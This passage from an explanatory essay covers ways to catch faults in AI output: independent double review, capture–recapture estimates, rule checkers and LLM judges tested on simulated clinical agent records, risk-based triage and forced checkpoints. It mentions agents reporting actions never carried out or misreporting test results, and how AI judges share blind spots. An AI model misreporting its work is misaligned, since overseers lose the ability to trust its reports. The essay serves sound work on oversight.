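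The second reviewer should work without seeing the first reviewer's verdict. Australia's BreastScreen Victoria has two radiologists read each mammogram and brings in a third when they disagree. This costs at least twice as much as a single reading, so it makes most sense where a miss does serious harm.

### Estimating the faults that neither reviewer found

Two independent reviews also let a team estimate how many faults both reviewers missed, without planting any. The method, called capture–recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Ecologists mark and release some fish, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

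Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 faults in a long report and the second finds 10, including 6 of the same ones.

| | Second reviewer found it | Second reviewer missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer found it | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| First reviewer missed it | 4 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Total | 10 | Unknown | Unknown |

The second reviewer found half of the faults that the first one had found. If the second reviewer also found half of all the faults, there must be 20:

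total faults = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together they found 16 different faults, so 4 remain unseen.

The calculation assumes that one reviewer finding a fault doesn't make the other any more or less likely to find it. If both overlook the same kind of fault, the estimate is too low. Suppose the report also contains ten invented references that neither reviewer would look up. The table stays the same and the estimate is still 4 unseen faults, but there are 14. If the reviewers concentrate on different chapters, they will share few finds and the estimate will be much too high.

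Small numbers also make the estimate rough. With five shared finds instead of six, the estimated total would be 24, and the number of unseen faults would rise from 4 to 7. False alarms have to be removed before the calculation, because a fault that only one reviewer imagined looks like a real fault that the other missed.

Even an estimate that is too low can be useful. If two careful readers are estimated to have missed ten faults in a safety report, the author should fix the report before anyone relies on it. If the estimate is zero, the organisation still needs another way to look for faults that both readers would miss.

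### Checks that need no judgment

Software such as RefChecker can look up every reference, and a simple text search can find "Regenerate response" or "as of my last knowledge update" in a second. Tests can check whether a program meets its known requirements. Reviewers should not have to do these checks themselves, only decide what a flag means.

Somebody still has to write the rules and keep them up to date. A phrase search finds only the phrases on its list, and authors can easily delete those phrases from their text. A clean result shows only that the output passed those checks, but it may make the next reader less careful.

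*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, November 2026) shows what rules can and can't do. The study used records of AI agents looking up test results and ordering drugs in a simulated hospital database. Ghafouri took 193 correct records and made 416 faulty copies, each with one error. The existing grading program for these tasks accepted all 38 records in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check, because the final order was still correct.

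Ghafouri also tested a stricter rule-based checker and six AI judges. The judges were language models that read each record and decided whether it contained an error:

| Error | Caught by the rule-based checker | Caught by a majority of the AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped laboratory check | 100% | 95% |
| Action reported but never carried out | 100% | 90% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 100% | 100% |
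| Right number with the wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 0% | 100% |
| Test result reported incorrectly | 70% | 35% |
| All eight kinds of error | 71% | 87% |

Together, the checker and the judges caught 97%. They would have caught about 96% if their misses had been independent, so they complemented each other well. The checker's rules found missing steps that some judges overlooked, and the judges found wrong codes that no rule covered.

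However, the checker's results may be too favourable. Ghafouri had used it to choose the correct records, so it could not raise a false alarm on any of them. The study therefore can't show how often it would raise one in a hospital.

### More AI judges

Adding more judges of the same kind helps much less than adding a different kind of check, so it is probably a poor substitute for a second human reviewer. Ghafouri scored judges by their catch rate minus their false alarm rate. The best single judge scored 0.81, and all six together scored about 0.85. The other five added little because the judges mostly made the same mistakes.

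This agrees with the earlier comparison of Claude Sonnet and Gemini, whose errors overlapped more with each other's than with people's. The six judges were open-weight models from 2025 or earlier, far less capable than the best models of late 2026. Newer judges would probably catch more errors, but they might still miss the same ones as each other.

The evidence shown to the AI judges mattered more than the number of judges. When they saw only the task and the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records and were no better than chance at telling correct records from faulty ones. They did far better when they also saw the agent's actions and what the database had returned. Adding the agent's reasoning didn't help overall, and it made them worse at catching misreported test results. An organisation that uses an AI judge should therefore give it the original evidence, not just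 the agent's account.

Some of the judges' failures resemble those of human reviewers. Ghafouri read the judges' explanations for 40 records they had called safe. In nine, the judge had noted that a reported value contradicted the database but passed the record anyway. MedGemma, a model adapted for medicine, still missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the general-purpose judges caught them all.

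False alarms become a problem when errors are rare. If 1% of records were faulty, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be right. In 1,000 records, a reviewer would have to check about 34 warnings to find eight or nine real errors. That is still much less work than reading all 1,000 records, but after many false alarms the reviewer might start dismissing warnings without checking them.

An AI judge may still be a better reviewer than the person it assists, as the automated check was in Anthropic's test with dangerous commands. Ghafouri's results suggest adding checks that fail in different ways. The added check may be a person in some cases and a rule in others.

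### Giving reviewers less to check

Organisations often ask people to review everything without giving them enough time to do it properly. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs a day, 20 of them faulty, and one reviewer has eight hours. The reviewer can spend about half a minute on each output and catch 20% of the faults, or nearly five minutes on each of 100 outputs and catch 80% of the faults in those. If software can rank the outputs by risk, and the riskiest 100 contain half of the faults, reviewing only those 100 would catch eight faults, compared with four from reviewing everything.

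| How the reviewer spends the day | Faults caught, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Skims all 1,000 outputs | 4 |
| Studies 100 chosen at random | 1 or 2 |
| Studies the riskiest 100 | 8 |
| Studies the riskiest 80 and 20 of the rest at random | 6 or 7 |

Triage, or choosing what to review by risk, catches twice as many faults as skimming. It also raises the share of faults in what the reviewer sees from 2% to 10%. People miss a smaller share of targets when targets are more common, so the reviewer might also be more alert.

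The benefit depends on how the software ranks outputs. If it puts the AI's least confident outputs first, confident errors will end up at the bottom, where nobody looks. Ranking by the harm an error could do avoids this, because an invented drug dose is dangerous however confident the AI was. But then somebody has to decide whose case is unimportant enough to go without human review, and a job applicant in the unreviewed group might reasonably object.

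Random sampling catches the fewest faults but shows whether the ranking works. In the last row of the table, the reviewer studies 20 random outputs a day from those the software rates as less risky. Over 50 working days, the reviewer checks 1,000 outputs and catches about ten faults, enough to show roughly how many faults are getting past the triage and what kind they are. If a whole batch comes from the same faulty process, finding a few errors in a sample can also justify returning the whole batch.

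Shorter sessions may help reviewers stay attentive. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre on aviation security, cites a study of false-threat results in which screeners' catch rate fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. A company could limit how many outputs a reviewer approves before a break, or have its coding agents submit small changes instead of one huge one. This takes more organising, and splitting a document between people can hide faults. If one person reads that a trial had 40 patients and another reads that it had 60, neither will see the contradiction.

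### Getting people to check

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. About 75% of those who answered the question about checking said they checked AI output at least some of the time, for example by comparing an answer with other sources online. The paper also cites a survey in which office workers said they checked AI output to ensure its quality but lacked the time to think about it critically.

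People probably overstate how much they check in such answers, and checking "some of the time" leaves plenty of room for missed faults. The survey also found that the odds of highly trusting generative AI's results were about 21 times as high among people who considered it very or extremely useful as among those who considered it not useful. If trust leads people to check less, those who rely on AI most may check it least, though the survey doesn't establish this. Respondents disliked general warnings that AI makes mistakes but reacted better to advice to check results.

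An organisation can go further and make a check compulsory. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps researchers review literature. It stops three times, and the researcher has to approve the search, choose the papers and accept the final report. After about 15 minutes with the system, 35% of the 63 participants said they had high trust in its summaries and reports without additional human checking, and 30% said they had low trust.

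The trusting participants might still have rejected a bad report. They were describing an attitude, and some may have taken "additional" to mean checks beyond the compulsory ones. But participants could pass each checkpoint with a single click, so the system couldn't detect whether they had read anything. Islam and colleagues propose making checkpoints more demanding where an error would do the most harm. For example, a researcher might have to open a cited paper and confirm that it supports a particular claim before accepting a report.

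People may resent this, as they did some forms of cognitive forcing, and they may learn to open the paper without reading it. A demanding checkpoint at every step would also use up the time the AI was supposed to save. An organisation could test whether a checkpoint is worth the trouble by planting faults and comparing how many of the faults people catch with a single click and with the more demanding version.

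Developers can also make faults easier to see. Participants in the literature-review study asked for clearer links between the AI's text and the papers behind it. A system that can't find a source could leave a visible gap in the bibliography instead of filling it with something plausible. This works only for faults the system can recognise, and warnings soon become easy to ignore when a page is full of them. But a reference that reads "SOURCE NOT FOUND" in red is harder to miss than one by "Firstname Lastname", and a publisher's software can block the manuscript until somebody has dealt with the missing source.
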